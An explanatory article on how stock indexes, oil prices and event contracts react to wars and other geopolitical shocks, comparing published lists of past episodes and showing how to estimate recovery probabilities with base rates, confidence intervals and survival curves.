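# How stock, oil and prediction-market prices respond to wars and other geopolitical shocks, and how quickly they recover

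## What is being forecast, and what the prices mean

A geopolitical shock is a war, attack, invasion or sudden escalation between states or armed groups that investors treat as news. Wars move financial prices within minutes, and the moves often reverse within weeks or months. Stocks usually fall, and oil usually rises if the fighting is near the fields and shipping lanes that supply it. On prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, the odds of a ceasefire or a wider war shift with each report. Investors, fuel buyers, governments and professional forecasters want to know how large these moves will be and how long they will last. In the Iran war of 2026, US stocks regained their pre-war level within about six weeks, but Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, was still far above its pre-war level on 30 November, at $95.66 a barrel (AsiaOne, *Oil falls and marks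 first monthly loss since June*, 2026).

### Stocks, oil and event contracts

A stock index is a weighted average of the share prices of a list of companies. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large American companies and the Dow Jones Industrial Average covers thirty; the DAX and the Nikkei are the German and Japanese equivalents. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on the profits investors expect and the yearly return they demand for bearing the risk. War news can lower expected profits and raise the return investors demand. The IMF's *How Rising Geopolitical Risks Weigh on Asset Prices* (2025) describes how conflict disrupts trade and investment and creates several months of added uncertainty about the economy, for which investors want compensation.

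These two channels can move a share's price by very different amounts. Take a company that investors expect to earn $5 a share every year forever. If they demand a 5% annual return, the share is worth $5 divided by 0.05, or $100. A war that destroys a tenth of one year's profit lowers that by about 50 cents, while one that leaves profits alone but raises the demanded return to 5.5% lowers it by about $9. So a short interruption to business cannot by itself explain a large fall. Either investors expect the damage to last, or they have become more wary of risk, and that wariness can fade quickly.

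The average effect is modest. The IMF puts the fall in stock prices during major geopolitical events at about 1 percentage point a month across countries and 2.5 points in emerging markets, rising to 5 points there when the event is an international military conflict. Large one-day moves caused by war have also become uncommon in the United States. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) examines the 1,179 days between 1900 and 2023 on which US stocks moved by at least 2.5%, using the next day's newspapers to identify the reason. Military action was a prominent cause in the first half of the twentieth century and a rare one after 1980. For 17% of the days the newspapers gave no identifiable reason, so it isn't safe to assume that an attack caused a fall in prices on the same day.

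Oil trades mostly through futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell a set quantity, typically 1,000 barrels, at a price fixed today for delivery in a stated later month. *What drives crude oil prices*, a guide by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of airlines, which buy futures to protect themselves against higher fuel prices. The "oil price" in the news is generally the futures price for the nearest month, rather than the spot price, which is for oil available now.

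War raises the oil price in two ways. The first is by reducing supply. New wells take years and drivers cannot quickly switch to another fuel, so, as the EIA explains, it can take a large price change to bring supply and demand back into balance. In a hypothetical case where a 10% price rise cut consumption by only 0.5%, the price would have to rise about 40% to make up for losing 2% of world supply. The second is by making traders fear a loss that has not happened. When they worry that stored oil and other producers' unused capacity are too small to cover a disruption, they pay more than current supply and demand would justify. The excess is a risk premium. It can disappear in a day, whereas a physical shortage lasts until the oil flows again, someone else replaces it or buyers learn to do without it.

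An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens by a deadline, and nothing otherwise. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of a contract trading at 75 cents that pays if more than eight inches of snow falls in New York on a given day. The buyer gains 25 cents if it does and loses 75 cents if it does not, so the purchase breaks even on average only if the chance of that much snow is 75%. People who think the chance is higher buy and people who think it is lower sell, so the price can be read as a probability. The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), also describes the prices as reflecting traders' aggregate beliefs in *Prediction Markets* (2026). Exchanges it supervises listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025.

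War news moves the price of an event contract only by changing how likely the event looks. Stock indexes and oil prices are harder to interpret because they reflect both the chance of a war and the damage investors think it would do.

### Why only surprise moves a price

Prices already contain what traders expect. Suppose an index would stand at 1,000 if peace were certain and at 900 if war were certain, and that investors simply weight the two by their probabilities. With a 20% chance of war the index stands at 0.2 × 900 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 980. What happens next depends on how likely the war already looked:

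| Chance of war beforehand | Index beforehand | Change if war starts | Change if peace becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 980 | −8.2% | +2.0% |
| 50% | 950 | −5.3% | +5.3% |
| 90% | 910 | −1.1% | +9.9% |

The war and the damage are the same in every row. In the bottom row, most of the fall came earlier, as war was becoming more likely, so a forecaster who starts measuring on the day of the first strike will miss that part of the fall.

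Research on company news rests on the same principle. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, illustrates it with 600 quarterly profit announcements by the thirty Dow companies. He sorts them by how far profits were above or below analysts' forecasts, not by the size of the profits, so a record profit 3% below forecast counts as bad news.

Oil jumped on news that made the 1991 Gulf War more likely, then fell sharply once the bombing began. On 9 January, a week before the US-led air campaign against Iraq, Secretary of State James Baker announced that his talks with Iraq's foreign minister had made no progress. Crude oil, which had fallen by nearly $4 earlier in the day, jumped $7.65 to $31 within minutes. It then fell back to close at $27.26, up only 9 cents on the day, and the Dow went from a gain of 42 points to a loss of 39, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Markets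 Plummet While Oil Prices Swing Wildly* (1991). The day after the bombing began, oil fell $10.56 to $21.44, its largest one-day fall at that time. That was ten cents below its price on the eve of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the previous August, though some forecasts had put oil at $60 in the event of war, the same newspaper reported in *Crude Plunges; Gasoline Prices to Dealers Cut* (1991). The Dow rose 4.6% and the DAX 7.6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dow's Point Gain 2nd-Biggest Ever*.

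Traders had expected a war, so the new information on 17 January was that the first strikes had met little resistance and that Saudi Arabia's oil installations were almost untouched. The International Energy Agency had also promised 2 million barrels a day from emergency reserves, so the fall in oil prices doesn't reflect the military news alone. That evening, when missiles struck Tel Aviv, oil went back up by $2 to $3.

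The invented index can reproduce this if "war" can mean a short war or a long one. Suppose the index would be at 960 in a short war and 840 in a long one, and investors think the two equally likely, which averages to the 900 used above. With war 90% likely, the index stands at 910. War then breaks out, the early reports are good, and investors now put the chance of a short war at 90%. The index rises about 4%, to 0.9 × 960 + 0.1 × 840 = 948, even though everyone considers the war bad for business.

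*The war puzzle* (Brune, Hens and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in the costliest American wars since 1939. When a war had a long prelude, US stocks tended to fall as it became more likely and rise around the time it began. Stocks fell when a war came as a surprise. They lost nearly 3% in a day after Pearl Harbor, nearly 5% after North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and about 5.7% within a week of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

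Good early news may explain the rise in January 1991, but Brune and colleagues doubt that hopes of a quick end explain the whole pattern. US stocks also rose in September 1939, when few people expected a short war. The researchers find it most workable to assume that investors dislike uncertainty itself and mark prices down most when the outcome is most uncertain. In the invented index, the variance of the outcome (a standard measure of its spread) at a 90% chance of war is 0.9 × 0.1 × 100², or 900. If investors take off 0.02 points for each unit of variance, the index stands at 910 − 18 = 892. It then rises to 900 if war becomes certain.

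The evidence for a general rule is thin, since it comes from eight war starts and mostly from US indices. The method searches for the date around which the average level of the index shifts most clearly, and the date it gives for the Gulf War is 4 February, eighteen days after the bombing began. In the surprise cases, the United States had just come under attack or had not yet joined the fighting, so the effect of surprise is hard to separate from that of America's role. The IMF also finds that investors price geopolitical risk in advance only "to some extent". But the direction of the first move clearly depends on what traders believed the day before, so a forecaster needs to know those beliefs before counting any past episode.

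### The measures, in one invented example

Suppose an index closes at 1,000 on the last day before a war. It closes at 980 on the first day of fighting, reaches its lowest close of 900 on the twentieth day, and closes at 1,005 on the fiftieth day, its first close at or above 1,000 since the war began.

The drawdown is the fall from a stated starting price to the lowest later price, here 10%. The recovery time is the number of days from the starting date until the price first closes at or above its starting level, here 50 calendar days. Exchanges close at weekends, so 50 calendar days include about 35 trading days. If "50 days" is unlabelled, it could mean about seven weeks (calendar days) or ten weeks (trading days).

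Only the first such close counts, even if the price doesn't stay there. Brent's spot price averaged about $71 in February 2026, based on EIA figures in Rigzone's *USA EIA Reveals Latest Oil Price Forecasts*. It fell to $69 on 2 July, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum, and was at $105 three weeks later, after new attacks on tankers, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA raises third-quarter Brent forecast to $85/bbl on Strait of Hormuz disruptions*.

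MacKinlay defines the abnormal return as the actual return minus the normal return, which is the return one would have expected without the event. The normal return has to be estimated. The invented index lost 2% on the first day of the war. If it gains 0.05% on an average day, its abnormal return was −2.05%. But suppose a bad American jobs report came out that morning and stocks fell by 1.5% around the world. If the index normally moves one for one with the world market, its abnormal return was only −0.5%. However, if the world market fell because of the war, subtracting its fall removes part of the effect one wants to measure. *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict*, which used this method, found statistically significant abnormal returns more often for wars between states than for civil wars.

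A base rate is the share of comparable past episodes in which a given outcome happened, and the reference class is the set of episodes counted. Suppose a forecaster finds 20 earlier wars that resemble the present one, and the index regained its starting level within 60 days in 14 of them. The base rate is 70%. A colleague forecasting the same outcome from the same records keeps only the five wars that interrupted oil supplies, finds that the index recovered in time in two of them, and gets 40%.

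Kiplinger's *The 'Nothing Ever Happens' Market* summarises a list of 25 shocks, including Pearl Harbor and the Boston Marathon bombing, kept by Sam Stovall, chief investment strategist at the research firm CFRA. US stocks were higher 30 days later in 11 cases, 60 days later in 16 and 90 days later in 18, or 72%. These figures do not measure recovery time, since an index can regain its old level on day 40 and lose it again by day 90.

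### Four questions that people run together

People who ask what the war will do to markets are usually asking four questions: how far stocks will fall, when stocks will return to their previous level, when oil will return to its previous price, and when the fighting will end. Any of these events can happen without the others.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and conquered it in about two days. On the first day, the Dow fell as many as 45 points but closed down 34.66, after Iraq announced that it planned to withdraw and some traders hoped for a quick settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Invasion Rocks Market; Dow Slides 34.66*. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% that day, which gave little idea of the drawdown that followed. By Kiplinger's figures, the index was down 14.5% ninety days later, long after the conquest had ended.

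The order was different in January 1991, when oil fell back below its pre-invasion price on the first full day of the air war, with six weeks of fighting still to come. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that on 22 February, before any ceasefire, the Dow closed at 2,889, a tenth higher than on 17 January, and oil hit a seven-month low. In June 2025, by contrast, the market recovery and the end of the twelve-day war came close together. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% on the day Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, then rebounded within the month after Iran answered with limited strikes on an American base.

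The four outcomes still influence one another. Cheaper oil was one reason stocks rose on 17 January 1991, because it eased fears of a deeper recession. Forecasters therefore cannot calculate the chance of two outcomes happening together by multiplying their probabilities, as they could with unrelated events. Multiplying a 70% chance that stocks recover within 60 days by a 50% chance of a ceasefire in the same period gives 35%, but the chance of both could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on how much the recovery relies on the ceasefire.

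## Choosing the past episodes and their starting dates

Within a week of the first strikes on Iran in February 2026, brokers were sending clients tables showing how far stocks fell after earlier wars. Many forecasters take their base rates from such tables. The tables give similar averages, with stocks falling by about 5% and recovering in about six weeks. But they cover different events and measure time in different units, and for one war they differ by 15 percentage points on the size of the fall and almost six years on the recovery time.

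### What is on the published lists

Smith's *Iran Escalation*, written for the brokerage LPL Financial, lists 26 completed episodes from Pearl Harbor to the attacks on Iran in June 2025. The mean drawdown of the S&P 500 is 4.4% and the mean recovery time is 38.8 days. Bogdanova's *Then and now* (2026), written for RBC Wealth Management, lists 20 military episodes since the Second World War. With one episode left out, the mean drawdown is 6.0% and the mean recovery time is 28 trading days, or about 39 calendar days. The two mean recovery times are nearly the same, but this is largely a coincidence because only nine episodes are on both lists.

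Deutsche Bank's 2020 list had 29 episodes, in which stocks typically took three weeks to reach their low and another three to recover. Krauskopf (2020) reported that the list included Britain's vote to leave the European Union but not the 2008 financial crisis, which the bank classed as market-driven. Northeastern Global News (2026) attributed to the bank both an average fall of 4% across 30 events and a typical fall of about 6%, without explaining the difference. *U.S. stocks are faring worse than during past geopolitical shocks* (Adinolfi) gives the bank's median fall as 6.1% and its mean recovery time as 109 days.

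Sam Stovall's list at CFRA has changed more. An early version had 14 "market shocks", and Fox Business' *Shocks and Stocks* gives Pearl Harbor and the 2011 Japanese tsunami as examples of such shocks. Bloomberg's *Wary Bulls Cling to History of War's Fleeting Market Impact* (2022) reports a later version with 24 events.

| List | Episodes | Fall to the low | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPL (Smith) | 26 | 4.4% (mean) | 38.8 days (mean) |
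| RBC (Bogdanova) | 20 | 6.0% (mean) | 28 trading days (mean, without 1973) |
| Deutsche Bank (Adinolfi) | about 30 | 6.1% (median) | 109 days (mean, with 1973) |
| CFRA (Bloomberg) | 24 | 5.5% (mean) | 52 days (mean) |

These four pieces of evidence overlap. Smith credits CFRA among his sources, and the first twenty rows of his table have the same averages that CIO's *Why Wall Street's Ho-Hum Reaction to Iran?* reported for CFRA's list in January 2020: a 1.2% fall on the first day, a 5.0% drawdown, 22 days to the low and 47 days to recovery. His table is evidently that list with six later episodes added. Those six were mild, with a mean drawdown of 2.5% and a mean recovery time of 11 days, and they account for the whole improvement in the averages since 2020.

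The units also need checking. Smith labels his columns only "days", and most rows seem to be in calendar days. He gives 189 days for the recovery from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and Bogdanova gives 131 trading days, but both counts end in early February 1991. Smith's row for Ukraine, however, seems to use trading days. It starts on 17 February 2022 and puts the low 13 days later. According to Northeastern Global News, the S&P 500 reached that low on 8 March, which was 19 calendar days later but the thirteenth trading day, counting 17 February as the first. CIO mistakenly counts the 189 days for Kuwait from the low instead of from the invasion, which would move the recovery from February to April.

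Some lists do not include drawdowns. *What Happens If The US Attacks Iran?* (Detrick, 2026), which the investment firm Carson Group published three days before the war, reports that the S&P 500 was up by a median of more than 5% six months after the events on its list. The median could be that high even if stocks had first fallen by 15% after every event.

### The 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Saturday 6 October 1973. In Smith's table, the S&P 500 rose 0.3% on the first trading day, was 0.6% below its pre-war level on the fifth day and had recovered by the sixth. In Bogdanova's table, which has the same starting date, the index fell 16.1% over 42 trading days and took six years to recover.

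The lists end episodes at different points. Smith's figures fit a rule that measures the first dip below the starting level and ends the episode at the first close back above it. Bogdanova ignores that brief recovery and follows the index down to its low in early December. The index later fell further. A second table in Smith's article, which gives returns after fixed periods, shows the S&P 500 down 43.2% a year after the war began.

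| Rule for the low | Fall after 6 October 1973 |
|---|---|
| Lowest close before the first return to the starting level | 0.6% |
| Low of the first large decline | 16.1% |
| Lowest close before the lasting recovery | at least 43.2% |

By the strict definition of recovery time, the S&P 500 needed no recovery at all, because it closed higher on the first trading day.

Smith's low figure is right for a narrow question, such as whether stocks will return to their pre-war level at any close within two weeks. It is misleading for anyone who wants to know how a war in the Middle East can affect a portfolio, because his 1973 episode ends before the Arab oil embargo, the event that makes that year worth studying. His table puts the recovery at about 12 October, and his second table dates the embargo to 16 October.

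Following the price for longer also makes it harder to separate the war's effect from other causes. Bogdanova blames mistakes in fiscal and monetary policy for part of the six-year recovery after 1973, so she leaves the episode out of her average recovery time. But she keeps it in her average drawdown, so the two averages cover different sets of wars. With 1973 included, her mean recovery time would be about 102 trading days instead of 28. Adding it to Smith's table would raise his mean from 39 days to about 123. Deutsche Bank includes the episode, with a recovery time of more than five and a half years, and Adinolfi notes that it heavily skews the bank's 109-day average.

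CFRA's 2020 averages match Smith's rows only if CFRA's list also showed a trivial dip for 1973. Yet Stovall later named the Yom Kippur War among the shocks that triggered or worsened American recessions and bear markets. According to Bloomberg, Marko Papic of the research firm Clocktower Group, whose list has more than 50 events, calls that war the exception to his finding that wars have been buying opportunities. He says stocks fell 16% at first and were down more than 40% a year later.

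A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing one window for every episode, say three months, before looking at any prices. The lowest close in the window gives the drawdown, and the date of the first recovery goes in a separate column. For 1973, this gives a drawdown of 16.1% and a first recovery within a week, so the early recovery did not mean the decline was over.

### The day of the event or the day markets began to fear it

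Because prices fall as a war becomes more likely, the starting date can change the result as much as the choice of low. Smith starts the Six-Day War of 1967 on 5 June, the day the fighting began, and finds a 1.5% fall that stocks recovered in two days. Bogdanova starts it on 14 May, during the build-up, and finds a 5.6% fall that stocks took 20 trading days to recover. For the Iraq war of 2003, she starts on 5 February and also finds a 5.6% fall. Smith's second table starts on 20 March, the day of the invasion, and shows stocks 1.9% higher a month later.

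Her row for the 1991 Gulf War starts on 1 January, so it includes a fall in the index before the bombing, whereas a list that started with the bombing would record only the jump that followed. The index reached its low six trading days later, on 9 January, the day the Baker talks failed. It was back at its starting level by 18 January, the day after the market jumped on the first news of the bombing.

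Anyone can look up the date of an event, and nobody can shift it to suit the result. Someone who instead starts an episode "when markets began to worry" has usually seen the price chart and may unintentionally pick the last peak before the fall, which makes the drawdown larger. Starting earlier can also mean counting the same fall twice. Bogdanova has the recovery from the invasion of Kuwait lasting until February 1991, so her entire Gulf War episode falls within that recovery.

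Sources can choose different starting dates for the same conflict. For the war in Ukraine, Bogdanova starts on 11 February 2022, Smith on 17 February and the brokerage Schwab on 24 February, the day of the invasion. Schwab dates the Kosovo conflict to February 1998, and the S&P 500 gained 5% over the following month. Bogdanova dates the intervention in Yugoslavia to March 1999 and finds a 4.1% fall in three trading days. In June 2025, Smith starts with the American strikes on Iran on the 21st and records no fall, while Bogdanova starts on the 12th, just before Israel's attack, and records a 1.3% fall.

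The choice of starting price makes a smaller difference. Smith reports a 16.9% drawdown after the invasion of Kuwait and Bogdanova reports 15.9%, because Bogdanova's figure leaves out the first day's fall. The last close before the news is the better starting price because the drawdown then includes the first reaction. For the attack on Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026, that is the close on Friday the 27th, although investors could not trade US stocks on the news until Monday.

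The best practice is to start the main count from the last close before the event, then repeat it from an earlier date set by a rule, such as the first day an index of war threats passed a chosen level. A wide gap between the two counts is a sign that investors had expected the war.

### Wars, terrorist attacks and assassinations

Seven of Smith's 26 episodes are terrorist attacks or shootings: the murder of President Kennedy, the Munich Olympics, the attempt on President Reagan, 11 September 2001, and the bombings in Madrid, London and Boston. They had an average drawdown of 3.6% and an average recovery time of 19 days, compared with 4.8% and 46 days for the other nineteen. Including them in the averages therefore makes the market declines that followed wars look slightly smaller and considerably shorter than they were.

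Including attacks gives a forecaster more cases, and attacks are more surprising than most wars, so they are useful for estimating the first day's fall. They are poor guides to recovery because a bombing is usually over in a day and does not close a shipping lane. The shootings of Kennedy and Reagan do not belong in a count of geopolitical shocks because they were not conflicts between states or armed groups.

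The attacks of 2001 show how hard it can be to separate an attack from a war. Smith starts on 11 September and finds an 11.6% drawdown. Bogdanova, who lists only military events, starts with the American campaign in Afghanistan on 7 October, after most of the shock had passed, and finds a 0.8% drawdown. Schwab's list of wars also starts on 7 October, but it shows a 25% loss because it measures the change in the index over a year.

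### Choosing episodes by a fixed rule

All these lists depend on someone's judgement of which events were important. The alternative is to write down a rule and include every episode it selects, even forgotten ones. Two academic projects provide the data for this.

*Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022) measures risk by counting newspaper articles about wars, attacks and the threat of them. Its main index uses ten American, British and Canadian newspapers and starts in 1985, while a longer one uses three American newspapers and starts in 1900. An article counts if, for example, "war" or "conflict" appears within two words of "risk", "fear" or "outbreak", or "troops" within two words of "attack". Other word combinations pick up nuclear threats, blockades and terrorism. The search excludes articles with words such as "movie", "anniversary" or "obituary". The count is divided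 by the total number of articles, so that the index does not rise just because newspapers publish more, and scaled so that the average for 1985–2019 is 100. On average about 3.3% of articles qualify, so a reading of 350 means that more than a tenth do.

In their *Online Appendix* (2021), Caldara and Iacoviello report that they checked the method by reading 2,400 of the selected articles. They found that 79% discussed high or rising tensions. Most of the rest were about past events or personal memories, and fewer than 1% were about falling tensions. A simple count of articles containing words like "war" or "military" was nearly as high in March 1991, after the Gulf War had ended, as in January, when the bombing began. The full index was much lower in March because it counts only articles with certain combinations of words.

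The index also has a daily version, which can help date the start of an episode. It jumped on April 8, 1986, when the United States accused Libya of sponsoring terrorism, a week before American aircraft bombed the country. Newspapers print the news a day late, so the researchers match each day's stock returns with the next day's index.

A forecaster needs a threshold to turn the index into a list of episodes. In a test of their results, Caldara and Iacoviello divide each reading by the average of the previous three years and keep the ten largest ratios. A reading of 200 gives a ratio of 2.5 if the previous three years averaged 80, but only 1.25 if they averaged 160. The rule therefore favours sudden changes, which suits a study of surprises, and passes over new fighting when earlier wars have already raised the index.

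Choosing episodes by a fixed level of the index gives a different list. Ruiz, in *Iran war among the biggest geopolitical shocks in 50 years*, counts only five occasions in half a century on which the weekly index reached 350, including the Iran war of 2026. These may be the best matches for a very large war, but five cases are too few for a precise base rate. A lower threshold adds cases, but they look less like the present one. The forecaster should set the threshold before seeing the stock returns, then check whether the answer changes much at nearby levels.

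Caldara and Iacoviello say in a 2019 draft of *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* that their index can be read as a measure of risks that matter mostly from a North American and British perspective. This bias matters little in a study of the S&P 500 but more in one of the Nikkei. The index also relies on a fixed set of keywords, which can miss articles from earlier decades, when reporters wrote differently. For *The AI-GPR Index* (2026), Iacoviello and Tong had a language model score 4.6 million articles from 1960 to 2025 on the seriousness of the risk each described, from 0 to 1. A human reader disagreed with 13% of the articles the model flagged and 21% of those the keyword search flagged. The new index is higher than the keyword index in the 1960s and 1970s, so a rule based on keywords may select too few episodes from those years.

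Better measurement also makes the estimated effect on stocks larger. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical-sized change) in the new index is associated with a weekly stock return 0.13 percentage points lower, compared with 0.09 points for the keyword index. Misclassified articles add noise, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. The European Central Bank used Iacoviello and Tong's data in a 2026 analysis of oil-related shocks. The peaks it marks include the civil war in Libya and the 2015 Paris attacks, neither of which is on Smith's or Bogdanova's list.

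The International Crisis Behavior project identifies crises by governments' perceptions instead of press coverage. Its founders began it in 1975 because researchers knew little about crises outside Europe or among weak states (International Crisis Behavior Project, *Project Info*). Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, count a state as in crisis when its top leaders see a threat to basic values, believe they have limited time to respond, and think they will very probably become involved in military hostilities. The project's *Version 16* has 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, or about five a year, while Smith's list has about one every three years.

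Most of those 512 crises could not have affected American share prices much. They are useful as a complete starting list, which a forecaster can narrow using conditions observable at the time, such as whether a major oil exporter was involved. The data stop before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so that war and later ones require another source. The crisis count is also surprisingly low during the Second World War, when the newspaper index was very high, so the count is better for finding the starts of crises than for measuring how much investors had to worry about.

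### Selection by hindsight

Suppose there have been 100 crises. Stocks fell 10% in ten of them and 1% in the other ninety, so the mean fall was 1.9%. Years later, a strategist remembers all ten large falls but only twenty of the small ones. The mean fall on the strategist's list is 4%, more than twice the true figure, even though each number is correct.

RCM Alternatives' *A Short History of Market-Moving Middle East Conflicts* (2026) may leave out conflicts that did not move prices, since its title suggests it covers only those that did. It lists 14 conflicts, with a mean drawdown of 4.6% and a median of 2.9%.

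The choice of episodes can also make wars look harmless to stocks. A column on the investment site MoneyShow covered six Middle East conflicts and reported that the S&P 500 was up 15.3% a year later. All six date from 2003 or later, so the list omits the wars of 1973 and 1990. If the 15.3% is a simple average, adding those two wars, with Smith's returns of −43.2% and +10.1%, lowers it to about 7%.

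The dates of the episodes can help reveal the bias. Nine of Smith's 26 episodes date from 2017 or later, and only one, the shooting of Reagan, dates from 1974 to 1989. Bogdanova lists three from those years: the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Grenada and Panama. The mean drawdown is 2.4% for Smith's nine recent episodes and 5.5% for the other seventeen. Investors may have become calmer about wars, but the list-makers may also have included small recent events and forgotten small old ones. Selecting episodes from both periods with the same threshold on the newspaper index would help to distinguish these explanations.

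Smith's table of drawdowns omits Germany's invasion of France in May 1940, although his table of returns includes it. Stocks lost 19.9% in the month after the invasion, slightly more than the deepest drawdown he lists, which followed Pearl Harbor. Adding the invasion would raise his mean drawdown from 4.4% to at least 5.0%.

Hindsight is harder to spot when a finding depends on a condition that can only be checked later. The bank BNY finds that US stocks have historically been higher in the months after a conflict "as long as there is no sustained energy supply shock". That may well be true, but on the first day of a war in the Gulf nobody knows whether the condition will hold. A forecaster would have to estimate the chance of a lasting supply shock and give past episodes that had one that much weight.

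Smith's own main conclusion has the same weakness. He finds that stocks gained an average of 9.8% in the year after shocks that were not near a recession, and lost an average of 9.8% after shocks that were. He counts the drone strike on Saudi oil facilities in September 2019 and the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020 as near a recession. That recession came with the coronavirus pandemic, which no investor could have known about at the time of the drone strike. To use his distinction in a forecast, one would have to reclassify each episode using the economic data available on its first day.

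## Turning the record into a probability of recovery

Forecasting questions usually have a deadline, such as whether the S&P 500 will close at or above its pre-war level within 30 days. The index recovered within 30 days in 17 of Smith's 26 episodes, or 65%, even though the mean recovery time was 38.8 days.

### Counting recoveries instead of averaging them

The recovery times in Smith's table, from shortest to longest, are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 15, 15, 18, 18, 19, 20, 23, 31, 36, 41, 41, 57, 65, 82, 189 and 307 days. The median is 18 days and the mean is about 39. Pearl Harbor (307) and the invasion of Kuwait (189) account for 496 of the 1,008 total days, and without them the mean would be about 21.

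The median also depends much less on which episodes are included. Leaving out the 1973 war cuts Bogdanova's mean by almost three-quarters, but her median only falls from 14.5 trading days to 14. The index recovered within 21 trading days, or about a month, in 12 of her 20 episodes, which is close to Smith's share.

The mean is unreliable here because waiting times in markets have a very long tail. Jensen, Johansen and Simonsen, in *Inverse Statistics in Economics*, took the Dow from 1896 to 2001, removed its long-term trend, and measured how long it took from each date to gain or lose 5%. The chance of a wait of exactly t days shrinks only in proportion to t^(−3/2), so slowly that the theoretical mean is infinite. The average of a sample from such a distribution never settles, because eventually there is a wait long enough to shift it. The upward trend in real stock prices shortens the longest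 waits, but one more war with a slow recovery can still change the mean of a list of 26 a lot.

A count also lets the forecaster update as the days pass. Of Smith's 26 episodes, 22 had recovered within 60 days (85%) and 24 within 90 (92%). Someone asked on day 30 about the following month should look only at the nine episodes that were still unfinished by then:

| Days since the event | Episodes not yet recovered | Recovered in the next 30 days |
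|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 17 (65%) |
| 7 | 16 | 9 (56%) |
| 30 | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| 60 | 4 | 2 (50%) |

The percentages fall gradually because the mild episodes end first. Ten ended within a week, and in most of those the index had barely fallen. The last two rows include too few cases to show much more than that recovery was still common after a slow start.

### What seven episodes can support

In seven of Smith's episodes the index fell by 5% or more: Pearl Harbor, Korea, the Cuban missile crisis, the Tet offensive, Kuwait, the attacks of September 2001 and Ukraine. The median recovery time for these seven was 65 days, and the index recovered within 30 days in only two, Cuba and Ukraine. It recovered within 30 days in fifteen of the other nineteen episodes, with a median of 6 days.

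Two in seven is 29%, but with only seven episodes, the true probability could easily be well above or below that. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 8% to 64%. It includes every probability p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of episodes. If p were 64%, for example, the standard error would be 18 points, and 29% would be just inside the limit. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval is 4% to 71%. For all 26 episodes together, the Wilson interval is 46% to 81%.

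With so few cases, small details of measurement also matter, so 29% is only a rough estimate. Stocks recovered from the September 2001 attacks in 31 days, so a deadline one day later would raise the share from two in seven to three in seven. Smith's 23 days for Ukraine are apparently trading days, equal to about 33 calendar days, and correcting that would lower the share to one in seven.

The seven cases do support the weaker claim that large falls take longer to recover from. If recovery time were unrelated to the size of the fall, seven episodes drawn at random from the 26 would include two or fewer quick recoveries only about 3% of the time. But part of the link is almost automatic, because a price that has fallen further has further to climb, and a longer episode has more time to reach a deep low.

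Bogdanova's list adds only five episodes to Smith's seven. Ten of its episodes had falls of 5% or more, and three of those recovered within 21 trading days, but five of the ten are already among Smith's. Together the lists contain twelve different episodes in which at least one list records a fall that large. Three recovered within 30 calendar days: Cuba, the Six-Day War and the 1991 Gulf War. That is 25%, with an interval of 9% to 53%. The effective sample is smaller than twelve because the Gulf War episode overlaps with the one for Kuwait.

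### Episodes that have not finished

The last row of the table Smith published in March 2026 covered the war that had just begun, and had question marks for the drawdown and recovery time. Any list that is kept up to date will contain such rows. Dropping them makes recoveries look faster than they are, because an episode stays unfinished until prices recover, which can take a week or six years, so the episodes missing at any given time are mostly slow ones.

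Suppose ten shocks hit a market in January. Stocks recover from eight of them in 20 days and from the other two in 400. A strategist who averages only the completed recoveries that December gets 20 days, but the average for all ten shocks is 96.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends with some of its patients still alive. Their usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier survival curve, which *Survival Analysis Part I* explains. Here "survival" means that the index is still below its starting level. On each day when at least one episode recovers, the forecaster divides the number of recoveries by the number of episodes still being followed just before, subtracts the result from one, and multiplies the running survival probability by it:

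S(new) = S(old) × (1 − recoveries that day ÷ episodes still being followed)

An unfinished episode counts among those being followed until its latest day, then drops out without counting as a recovery. For example, suppose Smith's seven large falls were joined by an eighth that is on day 40 and has not recovered. Recoveries on days 18, 23 and 31 lower the survival probability from 1 to 7/8, then 6/8, then 5/8. The unfinished episode drops out at day 40, leaving four episodes being followed. One of those recovers on day 65, so the probability falls to 5/8 × 3/4, or 47%.

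| Deadline | Recovered, with the unfinished episode left out | Recovered, from the survival curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 25% |
| 31 days | 43% | 38% |
| 65 days | 57% | 53% |

The median is the first day on which survival drops to 50% or less, here day 65. Calculating a mean would require knowing how the eighth episode ends. *Comparison of survival models and assessment of risk factors*, a study of heart patients in Addis Ababa, gives this reason for preferring the median, and also notes that survival times are skewed.

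The method assumes that unfinished episodes have the same prospects of recovery as past episodes had at the same age. This is reasonable when an episode is unfinished only because it began recently. The assumption would fail if whoever compiled the list stopped following wars once they became "really about inflation", because those episodes have the worst prospects.

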